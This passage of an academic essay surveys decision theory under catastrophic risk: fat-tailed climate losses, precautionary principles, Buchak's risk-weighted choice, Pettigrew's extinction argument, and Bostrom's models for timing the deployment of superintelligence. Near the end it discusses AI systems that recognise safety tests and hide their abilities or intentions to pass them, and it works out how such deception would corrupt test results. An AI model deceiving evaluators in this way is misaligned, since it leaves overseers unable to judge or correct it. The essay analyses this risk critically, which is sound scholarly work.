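The answer is infinite only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. The philosopher John Broome has questioned this, since we are a finite species on a finite planet. Suppose we treat a fall in consumption to about a millionth of its present level as the worst possible loss, so that falling further is no worse. In the example, it is then worth giving up about 2% of consumption to remove the one-in-a-thousand risk, which is still a lot for a danger that unlikely.

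The economist William Nordhaus argued that the theorem applies only under special conditions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Robert Pindyck added that if we limit how much an extra unit of consumption can be worth, a thin-tailed distribution may justify spending more than a fat-tailed one. The argument would also apply to any other danger with a fat tail. If it made preventing both climate disaster and pandemics infinitely valuable, a government couldn't use it to decide how to divide its budget between them.

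These criticisms seem to defeat the conclusion that expected losses are infinite, but Weitzman is still right that an analysis limited to the most likely levels of warming can miss most of the expected harm. The analysis should also include the worse outcomes, using the best estimates of their probabilities. A risk-neutral chooser has as much reason to include them as a cautious one.

### Precautionary principles

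Precautionary principles are meant to guide choices when we can't estimate probabilities well. The weak version holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions against serious environmental harm. Almost everyone can accept this, since we take precautions against uncertain harms all the time. The strong version holds that if we cannot rule out a serious harm, we must take precautions against it.

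Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle can forbid every option. Suppose warming has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. A cooling scheme would reduce that chance to 1% but has a separate 2% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The principle requires us to adopt the scheme because of the danger of warming, and to reject it because of the danger of the scheme. We can resolve the conflict by comparing the total risks, which are about 3% with the scheme and 5% without it. The principle would be just as unhelpful if we had no idea how likely the scheme was to go wrong, even though people designed it for that situation.

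The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule. He would choose by the worst case, using maximin, only under conditions adapted from Rawls:

1. The chooser has no reliable information about the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares relatively little about what might be gained above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.

Gardiner also restricts the rule to realistic threats, so that nobody can invoke it by inventing a disaster. With these restrictions, his rule is quite plausible. If one option guarantees everyone a good life and another offers slightly more but risks ruin, it would be strange to insist on the gamble. But such cases may not need a special rule, because a risk-neutral chooser would usually take the safe option too, unless she thought ruin extremely unlikely.

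The conditions for using maximin also rule out many real decisions. Buchak argues that the differences between the outcomes of climate policies are large even if no disaster occurs. If maximin applies only when such differences are unimportant, it can't be used to choose between most climate policies. If it applies more widely, it ignores costs that clearly matter. It also can't help when every option leaves some chance of catastrophe, because an option with a 1% chance of disaster has the same worst case as one with a 5% chance.

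Sunstein replaces the strong principle with more limited ones. When harm is irreversible, he thinks regulators should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, for the reason Arrow and Fisher gave. When harm is catastrophic, he thinks they should pay for a margin of safety, but only after considering what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. These principles avoid the paralysis of the strong version, but they leave open how much extra to pay. For irreversible harm, that depends on what we expect to learn, and for catastrophic harm, it depends partly on how much weight we should give to the worst case.

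### Buchak on climate change

Buchak answers that question with her risk principle. She considers two climate policies. An industrious policy allows unlimited emissions and has a 5% chance of leading to 6 degrees of warming. A precautionary policy limits emissions and reduces that chance to 1%. She assigns such warming a utility of −10,000 for future people and −1,000 for present people. If it doesn't happen, everyone has a utility of 500 under the industrious policy and 0 under the precautionary one.

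She represents a very cautious person with r(p) = p²·⁵, which gives the worst 5% of outcomes 12% of the weight and the worst half 82%. She speculates that this is close to the limit of reasonable caution.

| Group and attitude | Industrious policy | Precautionary policy |
|---|---|---|
| Future people, r(p) = p | **−25** | −100 |
| Future people, r(p) = p² | −524 | **−199** |
| Future people, r(p) = p²·⁵ | −764 | **−248** |
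| Present people, r(p) = p | **425** | −10 |
| Present people, r(p) = p²·⁵ | **319** | −25 |

The industrious policy is better for present people even if they are very cautious, but it is better for future people only if they are close to risk-neutral. Once their risk function r(p) is more cautious than about p¹·², the precautionary policy is better for them. We don't know future people's attitudes to risk, so the risk principle favours the precautionary policy on their behalf.

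Buchak argues against using the attitudes of people alive today as a guide. She holds that a small group may decide for a larger one only if the larger group has authorised it or the small group is representative, and we have no good reason to think that present people represent future people. She compares the choice to driving a carpool when the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to take them anyway, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. Buchak admits that she can't explain why caution should be the default. The example is persuasive, but it involves only a short delay, and the passengers might well complain if the repairs cost them a month's wages.

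The groups' interests still conflict. Buchak argues that future people's preferences should count for at least as much as present people's, because future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake. If we add up the values and treat present people as risk-neutral, the precautionary policy gains 516 units for each future person with r(p) = p²·⁵ and loses 435 for each present person, so it has the higher total even if the groups are the same size. With r(p) = p², the gain for each future person is only 325, so future people must outnumber present people by about a third for the policy to have the higher total. Buchak has in mind people who will live within the next 200 years or so, and there will probably be enough of them.

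On her figures, the case for precaution depends on risk aversion, but with modestly different figures it would not. If 6 degrees of warming had a utility below −11,875 for future people, even those who are risk-neutral would prefer the precautionary policy. At −20,000, the policy would benefit each of them by 325 units, as much as it benefits people with r(p) = p² in the original example. When the probability of disaster is small, using r(p) = p² is almost equivalent to doubling either the probability or the loss, and using r(p) = p²·⁵ is almost equivalent to multiplying either one by 2.5.

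Estimates of the probability and harm of extreme warming are uncertain by more than that. People who disagree about climate policy may therefore disagree more about the facts, or about how much future people count, than about risk. Caution about wellbeing will change the choice of policy only when a risk-neutral comparison is already fairly close.

Buchak's approach has clear advantages over the strong precautionary principle. It accounts for the downsides of precautions, and it has no threshold at which a harm becomes serious enough to matter. It also recommends taking the risk if the benefits are large enough. If the industrious policy brought future people 2,500 units instead of 500, even those with r(p) = p²·⁵ would prefer it.

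But her approach requires probabilities, and she leaves open what to do when these are imprecise or disputed. She sets aside cases in which present people stand to gain enormously from a risk that falls on future people. She also gives weight to the complaints future people would have if a gamble went badly, and in her example those people exist whichever policy we choose. If the catastrophe were human extinction, no future people would exist to complain.

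## Whether caution for future people favours preventing extinction

Caution may not favour preventing human extinction, although people usually think of prevention as the cautious choice. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes has extra reason to prevent extinction if it is the worst thing that could happen. But humanity could also survive for a very long time in misery, which might be worse. Preventing extinction makes that future slightly more likely, along with all the other long futures.

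Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, bases an argument on this possibility and addresses it to longtermists, who think the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that people's lives in it go well. They usually argue that spending money on these priorities does more expected good than spending it on anything else. Pettigrew grants their account of what is good and asks what follows if we are cautious instead of risk-neutral. He doesn't recommend extinction, and he remains agnostic about what to conclude from the argument.

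### Pettigrew's calculation

Pettigrew measures each future by its total wellbeing, in years of extraordinarily happy human life. He considers four possibilities:

| Future | Total wellbeing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people at a time flourish for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
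| Long and miserable: 10 billion people at a time suffer for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can choose between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. The fund therefore makes both the happy future and the miserable one more likely by the same small percentage.

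For a risk-neutral donor, the fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add about 7,000 years of life.

Now suppose the donor has r(p) = p². The happy future's probability of 1 in 100,000 gets a weight of only 1 in 10 billion, while the miserable future's weight roughly doubles, to 2 in 10 million. The miserable future then counts 2,000 times as much as the happy one, so making both slightly more likely is a change for the worse. On Pettigrew's figures, the fund has these effects, in millions of happy years:

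| Risk function | From the happy future | From middling futures | From the miserable future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | +1,010 | +1.0 | −10.1 | **+1,001** |
| r(p) = p¹·⁴ | +14.1 | +1.4 | −14.1 | **+1.4** |
| r(p) = p¹·⁵ | +4.8 | +1.5 | −15.2 | **−8.9** |
| r(p) = p² | +0.02 | +2.0 | −20.2 | **−18.2** |

The foundation's effects are almost exactly the reverse. Pettigrew reports that the foundation comes out best, and the fund worst, for exponents above 1.5, but the ranking changes at about 1.41. An exponent of 1.41 represents fairly mild caution. Someone with that attitude would prefer 38 happy years for certain to an even chance of 100 or none, whereas someone with r(p) = p² would accept 26.

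Caution changes the ranking mainly by reducing the weight given to the happy future, so the result depends on that future being very unlikely. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, the happy future would still be 100 times as likely, but the ranking would change only at an exponent of about 3. Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable, and that corresponds to an exponent of only about 2.6.

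### What the argument assumes

Pettigrew assumes that we should add up everyone's wellbeing, including that of people who will exist only if humanity survives. He also assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. A donor with r(p) = p² would prefer the fund only if the happy future were about 900 times as good as the miserable one is bad. But if the miserable future were more than about 100 times as bad as the happy one is good, even a risk-neutral donor would prefer the foundation.

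Pettigrew suggests that the miserable future might come about if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else. He assigns it a much lower probability than the happy future because longtermists expect average wellbeing to keep improving, as it has over the last thousand years.

Pettigrew's argument also depends on whose attitude to risk we use. In one version, donors use their own, so only those who are cautious enough should prefer the foundation. In a more ambitious version, everyone must use an attitude that combines those of the people affected and gives extra weight to the more cautious. He supports this version with the case of eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Their leader has no time to consult them, but knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

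This rule is looser than Buchak's risk principle, under which we assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless we know the person's own. Pettigrew thinks that principle is too strict, because it would forbid a gamble even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse it. We can't know the attitudes of people who don't exist yet, but most populations are risk-averse on the whole, so he expects the combined attitude to be quite cautious.

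Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They think people want the leader to turn back because continuing would expose the others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk. Their explanation seems at least as good as Pettigrew's, so the climbing case gives his rule little support.

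### What respect for each person requires

Mogensen objects to the version of the argument that applies to everyone. Buchak defends caution on other people's behalf by saying that we should take only risks nobody could reasonably reject. Mogensen argues that if we have to justify a gamble to each person, we can't combine their claims the way Pettigrew does.

Pettigrew adds up everyone's wellbeing in each outcome, then applies one risk function to the totals. We could instead work out what the gamble is worth to each person, using that person's own risk function, and add up the results. The two methods give the same answer if everyone is risk-neutral, agrees about the probabilities and will exist whatever happens, but they can give different answers if people are cautious.

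Mogensen shows this by dividing Allais's gambles between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have r(p) = p². The values in the last row are again based on $1 million being worth 1 unit to each of them and $5 million being worth 2.

| Tickets | Option E: Afryea, Beom-seok | Option F: Afryea, Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | $1m, $0 | $1m, $0 |
| 10 | $5m, $1m | $1m, $5m |
| 1 | $0, $1m | $1m, $0 |
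| Value to each | 0.990, 0.012 | 1, 0.020 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F. But on every ticket, E and F result in the same two prizes and differ at most in who gets which. Anyone who cares only about how good the outcome is should be indifferent between them, and Pettigrew's method permits either. Yet someone who chose E could not justify that choice to Afryea or Beom-seok.

Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires adding up what each person's gamble is worth to them. This is awkward for Pettigrew, because his argument addresses total utilitarians, and Mogensen thinks consequentialists like them can't consistently respect attitudes to risk in this way.

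### People who may never exist

To work out what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off they would be in every outcome. Mogensen argues that if they don't exist in some of the outcomes, they have no level of wellbeing there, so the gamble has no value for them that we could add to anyone else's. This problem arises for any choice that affects the chance of extinction, because such a choice also affects who will exist. Mogensen considers several ways around it.

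We could consider only the attitudes to risk of people who are certain to exist, and treat effects on everyone else as a separate, impersonal part of morality. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable. But hardly anyone in the distant future is certain to exist, so respect for attitudes to risk would then have almost no bearing on decisions about that future.

We could instead say that people who never exist have a wellbeing of zero. This would make the sums possible again and could bring back Pettigrew's conclusion. With r(p) = p², a 1-in-100,000 chance of existing happily would still get a weight of 1 in 10 billion, and a 1-in-10-million chance of existing in misery about twice its probability. But Mogensen does not find it credible that someone who never exists has any level of wellbeing, and borrows a comparison with logic, which has no temperature.

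A more complicated method is to take each possible population separately. We ask what the gamble is worth to each member if that population exists, add up the answers, and apply the risk function to the totals. When we already know who will exist, this gives the result Mogensen thinks respect requires. Timothy Luke Williamson supplied him with a counterexample for other cases. There are three equally likely states, everyone has r(p) = p², and the options G and H differ only in what happens to Csaba:

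| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba under G | 0 | 0 | Never exists |
| Csaba under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under G, each state has a different population, and the totals are 4, 10 and 10. The value of G is 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or 6.67.

Under H, all three people exist in both state 2 and state 3, so the method treats those states as a single gamble for that population. Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or nothing, worth 2.5 to each, and Csaba has an even chance of 1 or nothing, worth 0.25. The total is 5.25, so H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25, or 4.56. The method therefore ranks H well below G, although H differs only in that Csaba has a life worth living in state 3 instead of never existing.

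Mogensen says he knows of no method that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it isn't, though he doesn't prove that every method must fail. Until somebody finds one, we can't simply extend a principle about choosing for a patient to choices about whether future generations will exist.

### Pettigrew's answer

In *Utilitarianism and risk*, Pettigrew replies to an earlier draft of Mogensen's paper. He distinguishes the utilities that a moral theory supplies from the probabilities and attitudes to risk that it leaves open. Under total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is its total wellbeing. If rational people can differ about probabilities and risk, the theory doesn't specify whose probabilities and attitudes to risk we should use. Pettigrew thinks we owe the people affected a justification primarily for that choice, rather than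 for the act we then choose.

Pettigrew first makes the point with probabilities. Suppose one option is certain to produce 2 units of wellbeing, while another produces 5 if the stock market rises and nothing otherwise. Asa and Bea have the same evidence, but Asa thinks the chance of a rise is 50% and Bea thinks it is 25%. The gamble's expected wellbeing is 2.5 units by Asa's estimate and 1.25 by Bea's. A utilitarian choosing for them has to use some probability, and could reasonably look for one that can be justified to both. Doing so adds nothing to the value of the outcomes, and Pettigrew thinks the same is true of looking for an attitude to risk that can be justified to both.

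Pettigrew accepts that his method can override what everyone wants. Suppose Asa and Bea can have 2 units of wellbeing each, or take a gamble that will give 5 to one of them and nothing to the other. If both are cautious, they may prefer the certain 2. Pettigrew would still choose the gamble, because it guarantees a total of 5 instead of 4. He would tell them that they had been thinking about their own wellbeing rather than the total.

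In the published version of his paper, Mogensen responds that a consequentialist has no reason to favour the risk attitudes of the people affected if promoting good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons and several attitudes are equally good ways of promoting them. Any reason to favour those people's attitudes must come from respect for them, which would also count against choosing E. E does as well as F by Afryea and Beom-seok's shared attitude, but the chooser can't defend E on that basis, because the two options would tie whatever their attitude was.

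I think Mogensen is right about this case. Pettigrew can at least point to the extra unit of wellbeing when he overrides Asa and Bea, but choosing E gains nothing. However, Mogensen's objection doesn't affect the version of the argument in which donors use their own attitudes. A utilitarian who is cautious about total wellbeing can prefer the foundation without appealing to respect for anyone.

### Attitudes that depend on the choice

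Pettigrew's method needs only the total wellbeing in each outcome, so it avoids the problem of valuing gambles for people who may never exist. But if everyone must choose using a combination of the attitudes to risk of those affected, the choice may determine who will exist, and therefore which attitudes there are to combine.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to be risk-averse. A different child, born ten years later, is certain to be moderately satisfied and will grow up to be risk-seeking. The risk-averse child's attitude favours having waited, and the risk-seeking child's attitude favours having gambled, so whichever choice the parent makes will turn out to have been wrong.

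We might avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist under it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond with the example of another parent, who is choosing between a quiet suburb and a hectic city. In either place, the child is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, but both possible lives would be slightly better in the suburb. A child raised in the suburb will be cautious about risk, while one raised in the city will be bold. Suppose the possible levels of wellbeing are 11 and 1 in the suburb and 10 and 0 in the city. If the cautious child has r(p) = p², the suburb is worth 3.5, and if the bold child has r(p) = √p, the city is worth 7.07. Under this rule, the parent should move to the city because a child there would view the same odds more favourably.

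According to Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, Pettigrew expects difficulties like these, but holds that we should be cautious at least when every population that might exist would be cautious overall. They doubt that this condition holds, and point out that the puzzles return if populations are cautious to different degrees. An exponent of 1.3 favours the fund but one of 1.5 favours the foundation, so the degree matters, and nobody knows how cautious people will be in a million years.

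### Reducing the risk of misery directly

Even a very cautious donor has better options than hastening extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that if we can shift some probability away from the miserable future, it is better to shift it to a middling or happy future than to extinction, whatever our attitude to risk.

On Pettigrew's figures, the foundation is a very inefficient way to prevent misery, because it makes extinction more likely by 1 in 100,000 but makes the miserable future less likely by only about 1 in a trillion. With r(p) = p², a project that replaced the same 1-in-a-trillion chance of misery with an equal chance of a middling future, without making extinction more likely, would be worth about 20 million happy years, compared with the foundation's 18 million.

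Some work may reduce both dangers. The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* gives whistleblower protections at AI companies as an example that helps against both extinction and totalitarianism. If the fund's work also made the miserable future one part in 100,000 less likely, a donor with r(p) = p² would prefer the fund to doing nothing.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a peaceful, voluntary end to humanity is unlikely, because many people want children. Violent attempts to end humanity could leave the survivors in a worse world, making a miserable future more likely.

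They also find that Buchak's theory can have odd implications about waiting. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and on another planet will both become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that both will become utopias, worth 100 each. With r(p) = p², a cautious humanity would rather go extinct than take this gamble. If it waits before going extinct, it has a 50% chance of developing the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Going extinct now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so on this theory humanity should not wait, even though success would prevent a gamble it considers unacceptable. Waiting halves the probability of the best result but cuts its weight by three-quarters, from 0.49 to 0.12, while the weight of the worst result falls by less than half. This seems a reason to doubt the theory as a guide to choices about extinction.

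### Empirical and moral disagreements

It is an empirical question whether anyone could bring about a peaceful extinction, how much direct work against misery could achieve, and how probable a miserable future is. With r(p) = p², the fund is better than the foundation if the probability of a miserable future is below about 1 in 100 million, and worse if it is 1 in 10 million, the figure Pettigrew assumes. We have no evidence that could distinguish between these two figures.

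Caution still matters if the long future could not be bad on balance. Extinction is then the worst outcome, and the fund is better than the foundation for any attitude to risk. But with r(p) = p², the fund is worth only about 2 million happy years instead of a billion, because the happy future still gets almost no weight. That is far more than the 7,000 years from saving a hundred children, though the gap is smaller than longtermists suppose.

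Whether to count people who may never exist is a moral question. A strict person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Suppose extinction would take 40 years of life from each of 8 billion people. The fund would then save 3.2 million years in expectation, and with r(p) = p² it would be worth about 6.3 million. Caution then strengthens the case for preventing extinction, as people usually assume. But existing people might lose much less if humanity ended peacefully because people stopped having children. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations.

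Some people hold instead that we have reason to avoid creating miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. On this view, even a risk-neutral donor would reach Pettigrew's conclusion, because on his figures the fund does more harm than good. It adds 10.1 million years' worth of expected misery and saves existing people only 3.2 million years.

Whether to be cautious about total wellbeing is also a moral question, and someone can reject such caution while being cautious about their own life. If they reject it, preventing extinction is better unless miserable futures are about as likely as happy ones, or far worse than happy ones are good. But nearly all of the fund's expected gain of a billion years comes from making the happy future more likely by 1 in 10 billion, so a donor who avoids Pettigrew's conclusion by being risk-neutral is relying on a tiny chance of a vast benefit.

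## How much risk of catastrophe could justify deploying powerful AI

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting if we consider only the length and quality of existing people's lives. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might kill everyone, which would take decades of life from each person. But it might also cure the diseases of old age, and without it nearly everyone alive today will die within several decades anyway.

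### The surgery comparison

Some critics liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to surgery for advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient has a small but growing risk of dying each day and can expect to live only a few more months. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on how much risk she will tolerate, how much she stands to gain, and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available.

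Bostrom's paper covers only part of the question. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves the interests of people who may never exist to a separate analysis. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds, and says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

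(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the threshold would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, so that they had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom told a reader that he meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. Life expectancy is an average, so anyone who treats 97% as a limit on acceptable risk is assuming risk neutrality about years of life.

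### The threshold under other attitudes to risk

Bostrom allows for caution by assuming that extra years have diminishing returns. In his main version, x years of life have a utility of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means later years add less. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical value from health economics, in his models of when to launch but not in the go/no-go comparison.

The table does so and adds two other attitudes. Only the risk-neutral thresholds are Bostrom's; the rest are newly calculated from his figures, with death at launch counted as 0 years. The last column gives the highest risk of immediate death that a person would accept for a chance to double her remaining 40 years.

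| Attitude | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | If success gives 60 years | If success gives 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 97% | 33% | 50% |
| Diminishing returns, γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% | 40% |
| Risk-averse, r(p) = p² | 83% | 18% | 29% |
| Diminishing returns, γ = 0.9 | 30% | 4% | 7% |

In the first three rows, the assumed benefit affects the threshold far more than the attitude to risk does. Reducing the benefit from 1,400 years to 60 lowers the risk-neutral threshold by 64 percentage points. Replacing risk neutrality with r(p) = p² lowers the threshold by 14 points if success gives 1,400 years, 21 if it gives 80 and 15 if it gives 60.

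With γ = 0.9, however, the attitude to risk matters about as much as the benefit does. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even for a modest extra reward. Probably few would accept a 40% risk of death for that doubling either, but someone with γ = 0.26 would. Someone with γ = 0.9 would accept a 7% risk, which seems closer to what most people would say.

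On the other hand, γ = 0.9 gives absurd results in other cases. Someone with that γ would prefer one more month of life for certain to an even chance of 80 years or immediate death. Perhaps no single value of γ describes people well, because their reluctance to risk death doesn't come mainly from diminishing returns. They may care about finishing what they have started or raising their children, and an extra thousand years if they survive does not make up for losing those things if they die.

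If γ is 1 or more, Bostrom's formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify any risk of it. But this result depends on counting only future years. Suppose we count whole lives instead, and the average person has already lived 30 years. Her life then lasts 30 years in total if the launch fails, 70 if nobody launches, and 1,430 if the launch succeeds. Even with γ = 2, she would accept a risk of up to 42%. So we would have to decide which years to count before we could use a very high γ to judge how much risk is acceptable.

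### How long to wait

The go/no-go model leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose a ten-year delay would reduce the risk to 2%. About 22% of people now alive would die during those ten years at Bostrom's assumed death rate, but the rest would have a much better chance of surviving the launch. Launching now would then give a higher life expectancy only if the present risk were below 23%, compared with 97% in the go/no-go model.

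Bostrom's next model makes the date of launch a choice. People die at a constant yearly rate m₀ before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a constant fraction each year as safety research progresses. If s is the continuous rate of that decline, the risk at time t is p₀e^(−st), and life expectancy is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−st))/m₁

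The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. Life expectancy is highest if we launch as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, s is about 0.105, so we should launch when the risk falls to 18.6%. At about that level, the harm and benefit of waiting another year are equal. Waiting lowers the risk by nearly 2 percentage points, but 2.5% of people die during the year, and about four in five of them would have survived a launch.

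The table shows how the best delay changes as Bostrom adds more assumptions, if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
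| Also, γ = 0.26 | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Both very fast and very slow progress in safety research favour an earlier launch. If research halves the risk every year, a 50% initial risk justifies a wait of only 3.9 years, because the risk soon becomes small. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, we should launch immediately at a 50% risk, because the deaths during a wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful. For example, his formula implies a wait of about 31 years for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, although his table gives 14.3.

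In Bostrom's first model, with a 50% initial risk and progress of 10% a year, the best delay for a cautious chooser is only about three weeks longer than for a neutral one, if each person applies r(p) = p² to her own length of life. Because the possible gain is so large, what matters is her chance of living to enjoy it, and she could lose that chance either in the launch or by dying before it.

Discounting makes caution more important. At 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value, so the years people already expect to have are a larger share of what is at stake. Setting the caution parameter γ at 0.26 then adds 1.7 years to the best delay at a 50% risk. If there is no safety progress and life after the launch is no better than life now, discounting reduces the highest risk a neutral chooser would accept from 97% to about 44%. This degree of caution has a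 much smaller effect on that threshold.

### A short pause, with tests

Researchers can't yet work on the AI system that might be dangerous, because nobody has built it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the system, run it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He therefore separates the time until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready from any pause before people deploy it widely. He doesn't define AGI precisely or distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

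In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the annual rate jumps to 70% for about three and a half months, then falls to 25% for one year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause lasts 3.6 months if the risk today is 5%, just over nine months if it is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

These results depend largely on the assumed phases of progress. The pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years end exactly when the first and second bursts of progress end. If researchers needed five years to learn what Bostrom expects them to learn in 1.3, the best pause could be much longer. Even on his figures, a risk that began at 50% would still be about 20% at launch after the 1.3-year pause.

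Bostrom also finds that it can be worth reaching AGI sooner to begin this productive pause earlier. In the scenario with a 50% risk, if developers could build AGI immediately, the best policy would be to do so and then wait 1.3 years. This approach, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on developers being willing to stop once they have a system they could sell.

Testing gives people another reason to pause, since they may learn whether a launch is safe enough. In Bostrom's version, the risk when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, averaging 50%. Researchers run a test each time safety work removes another fifth of the remaining risk. A system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk, so a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Such a test can identify terrible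 systems but is poor at telling good ones from mediocre ones.

In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because systems that keep passing tests can be launched sooner. Testing raises expected utility in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%. Bostrom stresses that testing helps only if those who decide on deployment are willing and able to act on the results.

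The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) raises a more basic doubt in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. An AI system that recognises a test may hide its abilities or intentions. Researchers would then have to know that the system was not deceiving them before they could trust the test's result, which makes the procedure largely circular.

We can see how much this matters by changing Bostrom's test. By the time of the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. If the system passes, our estimate falls to about 24%. But if the three most dangerous kinds of system could always pass by deception, a pass would raise the estimate slightly, to about 41%.

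Pauses may also do harm. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen, including work moving to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban becoming permanent. If computer hardware keeps improving during a pause, AI may also advance more suddenly when the pause ends. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when competitors catch up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months, which leaves little room for the longer pauses in his own results.

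### Priority for the worse off

Giving priority to people who are badly off usually supports caution, as it does under Buchak's rank-weighted rule, but Bostrom argues that it supports launching powerful AI earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Those who are old or sick may also die before the odds of success improve.

Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 5 years left would gain on average from a launch if the risk of catastrophe were below 80%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only if it were below 22%. Giving extra weight to the first person's interests therefore raises the acceptable risk. With 1,400 years at stake, the thresholds are 99.6% and 95%, so the conflict almost disappears in the go/no-go model, though the two may still disagree about how long to wait.

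We also have to decide who counts as worse off. Bostrom thinks we could plausibly judge this by how many years people have left, or by how long their whole lives will be without superintelligence. He rejects the idea that people are better off simply for having already lived longer. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will each die at age 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far.

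One could instead hold that a full life lasts about 70 years and that living longer adds little. This view would give extra weight to the young and justify delaying deployment considerably longer. Bostrom replies that old age seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

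But Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. We could instead rank them by how their lives actually turn out. If a launch killed everyone, the worst off would include children who had lived only a few years, far less than an 80-year-old who died of heart disease because nobody launched. Priority for the worst off would then be a reason to delay. That reason would not be decisive, since some children die young anyway and superintelligence might save them, but it shows that Bostrom's conclusion depends on which ranking we use.

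### Richer lives and longer lives

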